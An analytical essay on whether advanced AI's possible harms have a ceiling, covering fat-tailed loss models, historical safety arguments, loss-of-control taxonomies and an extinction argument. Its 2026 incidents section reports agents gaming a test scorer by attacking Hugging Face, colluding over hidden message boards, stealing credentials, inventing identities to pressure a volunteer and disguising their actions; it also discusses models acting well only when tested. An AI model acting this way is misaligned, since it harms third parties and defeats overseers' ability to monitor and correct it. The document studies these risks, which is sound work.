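# Whether the possible harms from advanced AI are bounded, and how that affects restraint

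## What does it mean for a technology's possible harm to be bounded?

A technology's possible harm is bounded when people can estimate its worst case before they use it. The builders of a dam know how much water it will hold and which towns lie below it, so they can estimate the worst flood and weigh it against the benefit of the electricity. Harm is open-ended when it has no known limit short of losing everything at stake. Many researchers and heads of AI companies believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do open-ended harm. Others expect physical, economic and institutional constraints to limit the harm. Companies and states that profit from building AI have to decide how fast to go without knowing who is right, and the case for restraint depends heavily on which view is correct.

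Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as opposed to models trained for one task. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is one possible cause of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates an active form, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people hand over decisions to systems too opaque or too fast for them to check, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition makes the passive form more likely, since a company afraid of falling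 behind may delegate more than it otherwise would.

### Four kinds of bound

A bound can apply to the size of a harm, its spread, the chance of recovery from it, or what anyone knows about it in advance. A technology may have some of these bounds but not others.

A bound on size limits how much a technology can destroy. For example, no event can kill more people than are alive. A bound on spread limits where the harm reaches and how long it lasts. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses this second kind of bound to distinguish nuclear energy, whose harm it calls "comparatively limited and better characterized", from genetically modified organisms, which it treats as a risk to the whole globe. Its verdict on the crops is contested, but the difference between regional and global harm matters either way,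 because an accident that ruins one region leaves other regions able to help.

Whether civilisation can recover from a harm is a separate question from how many people it affects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can still recover. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. It is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, and the second kind could leave most people alive.

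The bound on knowledge is the hardest to see. It exists when someone can estimate how likely each size of loss is. A motor insurer can do this because it knows the average rate of accidents and has fitted a curve to the sizes of past claims. It multiplies the rate by the average claim size to get the expected yearly bill. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses this insurance model and argues that the difficulty for advanced AI comes a step earlier, because analysts cannot yet list the kinds of event that the curve would have to cover. For example, if an AI system helped someone to make a biological weapon, there are no past claims to show what the weapon would look like or how the attacker would release it.

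*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated severity from 1 to 5 on the assumption that companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. They put substantial probability on both the catastrophic level and the middle of the scale, which suggests that they disagree less about whether harm will come than about how much. The top level started at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage and had no upper limit. A bad epidemic and human extinction could therefore get the same rating, so the survey doesn't show where the experts would put a ceiling on harm. The word "catastrophic" doesn't identify a consistent scale of harm either, because *The AI Risk Spectrum* starts it at about 800 million people affected and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) starts it at several million deaths.

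In the debate over AI, "unbounded" harm usually means harm with no known ceiling, and hardly anyone claims that the harm could be literally infinite. The number of people alive limits how many could die, but it doesn't limit how much value could be lost. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers an accident that would destroy the Earth. It counts 6.5 billion deaths, the end of the natural environment and the loss of all future generations, and suggests that the last of these might well be the greatest loss. How much greater depends on how many people would have lived and how much weight one gives them, and no measurement will settle that. A legal limit on what a nuclear operator must pay doesn't limit the harm either, since the victims bear whatever exceeds it.

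### What a ceiling does to the average

Suppose the smallest serious accident with some technology costs $1 billion, and the chance of a loss above x billion dollars is (1/x)^0.5. This is a power law, and 0.5 is its tail exponent. The lower the exponent, the more likely very large losses are. Half of these accidents cost less than $4 billion. One in ten costs more than $100 billion, and one in 316 costs more than $100 trillion, which is close to a year's output of the world economy.

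Now put a cap, H, on the loss, so that any accident that would have cost more costs exactly H. With H in billions, the expected loss is

1 + ∫₁ᴴ x^(−0.5) dx = 2√H − 1.

At a cap of $100 trillion, H is 100,000 and the expected loss is about $631 billion. The typical accident costs $4 billion, and the average is more than 150 times that. Half of the average comes from the one accident in 316 that reaches the cap. Raising the cap tenfold multiplies the average by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Had the tail exponent been 1.5, the same exercise would have given a very different result:

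| Cap on the loss | Expected loss, tail exponent 0.5 | Expected loss, tail exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $62 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $10 trillion | $199 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $100 trillion | $631 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $1,999 billion | $3.0 billion |

An insurer facing the losses in the right-hand column can ignore the cap. In the middle column, the average loss depends almost entirely on the cap, and a short record of accidents will not reveal where the cap lies. Without a cap, the mean is infinite whenever the tail exponent is 1 or less. (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the threshold as 2 because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is higher by one.) Any finite list of losses still has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, that average jumps whenever a new record loss arrives and never settles.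 Distributions in which extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average are called fat-tailed.

The number of people a war can kill is bounded by the world's population, but the average of past wars still understates the expected toll. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. The raw data have a tail exponent of about 0.65, which would imply an infinite mean. Because deaths could not exceed the population, then 7.2 billion, Cirillo and Taleb transformed the death counts so that this ceiling moved to infinity, fitted a standard fat-tailed curve, and converted the result back. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with past deaths rescaled to the modern population, the plain average was 17.7 million deaths per conflict and the corrected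 mean was 36.9 million, about double. The plain average is lower because the worst wars that the curve allows have not happened yet. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) finds the same pattern for pandemics.

Cirillo and Taleb needed only the ceiling's order of magnitude. When they raised the ceiling from 7.2 to 9 billion people, the corrected mean rose only to 40.4 million. They got that order of magnitude from a population count, not from the history of war. Anyone repeating the exercise for the value of humanity's future would have no such count to use.

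### Arguing for a ceiling in advance

People can sometimes establish a limit on a technology's possible harm before anything has gone wrong. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might start runaway fusion in the air and burn up the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division.

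In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two other physicists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, wrote out an answer to whether a nuclear explosion could start a reaction that spread through the air. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. They compared the energy very hot air gains when nitrogen nuclei fuse with the energy it loses when its electrons emit radiation, which escapes because the surrounding air is too transparent to trap it. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the worst: every sufficiently close collision produced a reaction, each reaction released a lot of energy, and all that energy stayed where it was released. Losses still exceeded gains. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, which bothered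 them, but heating enough air to such temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering, and a further cooling effect would have increased as the fireball grew. They still asked for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated what it would take for an explosion to spread through the sea, and found that it would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one.

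According to a well-known story, the physicist Arthur Compton backed the first test because he and his colleagues had put the chance of ignition below three in 100,000, or three in a million in other tellings. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the story apocryphal but borrows the name, proposing a "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that experts do not agree on this probability. Knowing it would be useful, but it would not tell us how large the loss could be. The Los Alamos physicists had stronger grounds than a low probability, because they could write down the mechanism for ignition and show that it was too weak.

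Particle colliders led to a different kind of argument. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN, the European physics laboratory, critics feared that its collisions might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) replied that the Earth, the Sun and other stars had survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times since it formed, as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes would make. Across the visible universe, the figure is about 10³¹ programmes.

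Ellis and colleagues discuss a gap in the comparison between cosmic rays and colliders. A cosmic ray hits a planet at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through, whereas a collider could make something slow enough to stay. They address this by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes and have survived being hit by cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that CERN's 2003 safety study had relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate. By 2008 a prominent physicist had questioned that theory, and the new review relied on cosmic rays instead. The conclusion stayed the same, but the main reason for it changed. Whether that is reassuring or worrying depends on how independent one thinks the two reasons were.

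### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wanted the probability without that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the safety argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the original calculation would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks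 in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the LHC safety case spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Using that figure in place of 10⁻⁹ would still give a total of about 10⁻⁷.

Ord and colleagues think that assuming one in a thousand arguments is flawed is, if anything, too optimistic. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that top journals get. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider needed around 30 steps, so an error rate of just 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis. That collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk, but anyone making it must live on an Earth that survived, whatever the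 odds were. The researchers fixed the argument and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, an error did cause harm. The bomb's designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

A flaw in an argument can mean the true risk is higher or lower than a middling estimate. When the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, so doubt about the argument raises it. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate that disaster is nearly certain. One objection is that applying the formula would rule out everything, since any argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce the doubt. The LHC case had three in sequence: black holes should evaporate; if they did not, they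 should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth and other bodies, which have survived; and if they were both stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars would still limit how fast they could grow.

The formula's main weakness is that it depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know this value. Their own example uses 1 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 used in the calculation above, which raises the result from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny estimate can't be trusted than for producing a better one.

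Like a probability estimate, a ceiling on harm needs to be corrected for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Under the earlier power law with exponent 0.5, capping the loss at $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $62 billion. If there is one chance in ten that the argument for the cap fails and the true cap is $1,000 trillion, the expected loss rises to about $256 billion. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss barely changes. A ceiling on AI's harms can therefore be useful without being certain, but one that a tenth of well-informed people doubt lowers the expected loss much less than it appears to.

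### Degrees of lost control

Much of the argument about open-ended harm from AI concerns loss of control, a phrase that covers events of very different scale. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reserves the term for AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, already happens.

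Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to sort this out. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 with enough detail to price. They then graded each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process that it has started. The result is a taxonomy of three degrees:

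- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it at little or no cost. A coding system that wiped a company's database after instructions to change nothing is an example. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's highest economic threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. It runs from the $1.4 billion line up to existential catastrophe, and 8 of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.
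- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other 4 scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control in the strict sense. They warn that none of the boundaries is exact, and the literature has no agreed figure for the upper one. They also used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is severe but quick to stop, or one that is mild but impossible to stop. They left gradual human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain to estimate in economic terms, although it might be permanent too. The three degrees have nevertheless come into wider use, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates them.

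In this taxonomy, "bounded" means that people eventually contain the event, which is a narrower sense than in the phrase "bounded harm". It does not imply that anyone could have estimated the damage beforehand, and the scenarios given a dollar value, including extinction, range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues also think that an event could cascade from one degree into the next, and that people might not be able to tell, at the time, when they had lost control.

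## Why might harm from advanced AI have no known ceiling?

Los Alamos physicists had an argument that ruled out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere, but nobody has a similar argument limiting the harm from advanced AI. The case for open-ended harm therefore rests largely on the apparent absence of the usual grounds for setting a ceiling. A fire, for example, goes out when its fuel is gone, but it is harder to say what would run out for an AI system that can work on any subject, run in thousands of copies and change its methods when people block it.

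### Six mechanisms and the bounds they remove

Developers train a single model to write software, read biology papers and draft persuasive text, so the same model could do harm in any field where thinking helps. Even a narrow system can have a dangerous use close to its intended one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers changed an AI system for designing non-toxic drugs so that it favoured toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. These were only designs, and an analyst who had studied the original system would at least have known to worry about chemistry. With a general-purpose model, an analyst can't narrow the search in this way, and nobody can list the kinds of event to prepare for. Generality doesn't raise the limit on any one kind of harm, however, so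 an AI system that robs a bank still can't take more than the bank has.

Running another copy of a frontier model costs little compared with training it, so harm can appear in many places at once, which removes the limit on how far it can spread. Copies also share their faults. If ten human inspectors each miss a defect one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it one time in ten billion. Ten copies of one model looking at the same evidence may all miss it one time in ten.

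An AI system pursuing a goal may treat a safeguard as an obstacle and look for a way round it, which a reactor fire can't do. Suppose three independent barriers each stop nine attempts in ten, so that one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. That protects well against a single accident, but over a thousand attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the system learns nothing from its failures. If it does learn, a barrier's past record is a poor guide to how well it will work in future. Adaptation therefore weakens the bound on knowledge. It also threatens the bound on recovery, because people can't count on the harm stopping on its own.

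Recursive self-improvement would undermine any ceiling based on what current models can do. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. He has access to internal data that outsiders can't easily check. How much the change matters depends on how far each gain in capability speeds up the next one. A simple model writes capability as C and its growth as

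dC/dt = kCᵃ,

where k is a constant and the exponent a measures the strength of the feedback. If a is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If a is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If a is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings would fit into twice the time of the first. No real system could follow that last curve for long, because it would run short of chips, electricity or experimental results. But a safety team that tests a model today would need to know where the curve flattens before it could put a limit on the harm from next year's model. Self-improvement therefore removes the bound on knowledge, and it may raise the bound on size by an unknown amount.

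AI systems could also help people build other dangerous technologies, in which case the worst harm from AI is at least as bad as the worst harm from those technologies. Engineered pathogens are the standard example because they copy themselves, so their spread has no natural limit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that within 100 days of scientists identifying and sequencing the omicron variant of COVID-19, about one American in four and one European in two had caught it. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If each of those people had a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing a pathogen in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.3%. If AI assistance raised the number of people to 3 million, the risk would be about 26%. The one-in-ten-million figure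 is only an illustration, and the increase to 3 million rests on the contested assumption that good advice can replace years of laboratory practice.

Pathogens may not be the worst case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is, roughly, that continued invention will at some point produce a technology that devastates civilisation unless people govern themselves very differently. Some biologists worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Nobody knows whether a small group could cheaply make a technology that would end civilisation. If such a technology is possible, faster research would probably lead to it sooner.

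If a harm is permanent, recovery can't limit the total damage. Extinction is permanent, and a tyranny could be too. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss AI-based censorship and mass surveillance as ways to concentrate power irreversibly. Past tyrants have needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. A government with automated security forces would depend on far fewer people. "Irreversibly" is still a strong word, since such a regime would have to survive foreign rivals, internal quarrels and technical failures for as long as there were people to rule. Humans could also lose influence gradually and permanently without a tyrant taking power.

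### The argument for extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit where Hendrycks and his co-authors worked, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no mechanism and no probability, so it is evidence about who takes the risk seriously and says little about how extinction would happen. One common version of the argument behind it has five premises:

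1. Developers will build AI systems that far exceed people at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and research.
2. At least one of these systems will pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.
3. That system will gather resources and resist correction, because both are useful for almost any goal.
4. People, together with the AI systems they still control, will fail to stop it.
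5. It will use the world's resources in ways that leave people unable to survive.

The conclusion is that humanity will go extinct. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 33% for the conclusion. Lowering premise 4 to 10% reduces that to about 4%. People could also cause extinction by misusing AI, so neither figure is the total risk of extinction.

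The case for open-ended harm depends most on premise 4. If the first three premises are true but people can still stop the system, the result is an accident that ends, though it may do great damage. Premise 5 matters less, because a system that nobody could stop might leave people alive and still deprive them of any say in their future. Premise 3 is also open to dispute, since Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that seeking power might be rational for AI systems in some cases.

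The mechanisms above support premise 4. A system that can copy itself, adapt to countermeasures and improve its own abilities would be much harder to stop than a human criminal. It might also be given access freely. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to give AI systems wider permissions in high-stakes settings because they benefit from doing so. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems already have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The main objection is that one system, or one group of systems, would face everyone else and all of their tools, so being cleverer than any single person might not be enough. Researchers who see AI as a normal technology reject the premise for roughly that reason.

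### Misuse, loss of control and gradual disempowerment

Misuse, gradual disempowerment and extinction through loss of control are all routes to open-ended harm. Each is open-ended for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

| Route | Source of the harm | Why it is open-ended | Would an AI system that always obeyed prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People with harmful aims | AI may put self-spreading weapons within reach of many more people | No |
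| Loss of control | An AI system that people can't correct | The system may keep working against attempts to stop it | Mostly |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many separate choices to rely on AI | People lose the means they would use to reverse it | No |

The worst case from misuse depends on which technologies the model can help with and who gets access to it. An attacker needs an obedient model, so making models follow instructions more reliably can't remove this risk unless they also refuse some instructions. A terrorist group also needs to succeed only once. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a careless group can do as much damage as a malicious one. A single research team can release a dangerous model to the public, however cautious all the others are.

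The harm from a loss of control is open-ended because people may be unable to stop it even if they decide to. Better alignment, meaning training that makes a system pursue the goals its developers intend, addresses this risk directly but may not be sufficient. Stix and colleagues argue that a well-aligned system could still malfunction and that, if it had enough access, the malfunction could also lead to a loss of control.

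In gradual disempowerment, companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, and each step may be sensible for whoever takes it. This requires no attack and no disobedient system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such competition could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems, and that AI systems could eventually displace humanity. People have political influence partly because governments and employers need their work, taxes and military service. If AI systems supplied all three, strikes would lose their force, and governments would have less reason to listen to voters.

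The harm from disempowerment has no obvious ceiling because no single event would prompt people to act, and by the time most of them objected, they might have little power left. This route to harm is also the hardest to test. Laws and property rights might protect people who no longer work, as they protect many retired people now. It's unclear how bad the outcome would be if people lived comfortably but decided very little. Some would call that an existential catastrophe and others would accept it, and evidence about AI can't settle their disagreement because it is about values.

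### The incidents of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 provided evidence about premises 2 and 3. All three involved AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and happened during tests of how well models could attack computer systems.

In July OpenAI ran such a test on tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI accepted that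 figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their written reasoning acknowledged that it was outside their task. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains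 that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because the company's scorer lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

The damage was small compared with the number of agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI noticed on 19 July, eight days after the main attack on Hugging Face began. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (Defense One, 2026), but she was comparing the agents' behaviour, not the losses. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They did not examine whether the attacking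 agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's online application. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

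Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error made this untrue. The company saw no evidence that any model was pursuing its own goal, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, and it fits some of the runs better than others. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but the oldest continued in all four of its runs despite recognising the same thing.

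The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, and AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

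The frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on the test. Anthropic found it in about one run in 23,500 and AISI in one run in 12. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not break out of its test environment. Neither rate can be applied to ordinary use.

The incidents give premise 2 real support, since agents did harmful things that their developers had not intended. They also give some support to premise 3. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Agents also showed signs of adapting. When someone challenged the agent in AISI's worst case, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. At OpenAI, staff repairing an outage in early July cleared a message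 board that agents had been using, and agents built another within days.

The incidents give premise 4 very little support. AISI ended all of its runs within an hour of the first alert. Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. Much of the July attack faded because the agents' runs ended, and nothing suggests they could have kept themselves going. But containment sometimes depended on luck or alertness. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

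### From small damage to a missing ceiling

Amodei accepts that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a group of agents that is similarly misaligned and more capable. In September 2026, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep rising after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

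Amodei's inference assumes that capability rises while misalignment and defences stay roughly where they were in July, but both could change. OpenAI says it has tightened isolation and put more computing power into monitoring, Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. Defences might still improve too slowly, and OpenAI expects many outside models to reach similar capabilities soon. Amodei's figure is best read as an informed warning from someone with a commercial stake in the industry. Even if it is right, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be a bounded loss of control in Stix and colleagues' terms, provided people eventually regained control of the network. The July incident provides the least evidence for the open-ended part of his claim, which is that the damage would keep rising.

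We can't tell from small accidents where a ceiling lies. Under the earlier power law with exponent 0.5, 68% of serious accidents cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, whether the cap is $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion. Seeing even a hundred accidents of that size would therefore not change the odds between the two caps. The incidents of 2026 cost far less than $1 billion, so they don't help us locate the ceiling either.

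They can still change how often someone expects a serious accident, and therefore the expected loss. With a cap of $100 trillion, the average serious accident in the same model costs $631 billion. The expected loss is then about $6 billion a year if there is one such accident per century, and about $63 billion a year if there is one per decade. After 2026, a person who had assumed that agents would stay within their instructions has good reason to move towards the higher figure. The true figure could still be above or below that, by an amount that depends on the cap.

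## What could limit the worst harm from advanced AI?

Small accidents don't show how bad the worst harm from AI could be, so anyone who believes that harm is bounded needs some other reason to think so. Some researchers expect slow institutions, physical obstacles and good defences to limit the harm without anyone having to agree on a limit. Others think people will have to limit it deliberately, either by making AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or by agreeing on how capable AI may become.

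### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They separate methods (new techniques and models), applications (the products companies build from them, such as a code editor) and adoption (people and organisations changing how they work to use the products). A laboratory can release a better model within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible when it fails. Electric motors took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings.

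Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes have the worst consequences. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan similarly says that AI agents that write research reports have been more useful than those that shop online, because shopping involves costly actions in the real world.

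Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A capable system can do little until someone gives it passwords, money or machinery, and whoever does so can also restrict its permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs. They argue that a system that took orders disastrously literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. Some errors will get through anyway, so they want policy to aim at resilience, society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. None of this quantifies the worst case, but slow adoption would limit how far harm spreads, and resilience would keep recovery possible.

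In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called it strange that some readers had become more sympathetic to the normal-technology thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, since the thesis was never a forecast that models would stop improving. By the same reasoning, the impressive models of 2026 are only weak evidence against it.

A more serious problem is that some harms can happen before a model is widely adopted. AI companies are the first to use their own models, so sceptical customers can't delay that use. For example, most of the agents in the test that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. Terrorists could also use AI without waiting for a regulator's approval.

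This shortcut matters most in AI research itself. In the OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that its models improved much faster that year on one measure of quality. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI has rated one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, "high" for self-improvement. Pachocki thinks many AI-made discoveries about training could arrive at once as soon as 2027, as had just happened in mathematics. He concedes that training research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take chips and time. So there is good evidence that progress in methods sped up in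 2026, but much weaker evidence that AI was the main cause.

Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising when people are testing them. That would undermine the idea that a system earns trust through small jobs, because a system that behaved well only when tested could still do all of those jobs well.

Slow adoption limits the speed of harm more than the total amount. The extra time helps if people use it to find and fix problems. But slow adoption offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which would happen through the kind of ordinary, step-by-step adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

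### Physical obstacles to extinction

Extinction has physical requirements that researchers can check. A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, did so in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, a member of the team, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that they started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A catastrophe did not count as extinction if the survivors could rebuild the population.

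Nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, even if an AI system fired all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland.

The team judged engineered pandemics a plausible but very difficult route to human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to find them and kill them in some other way.

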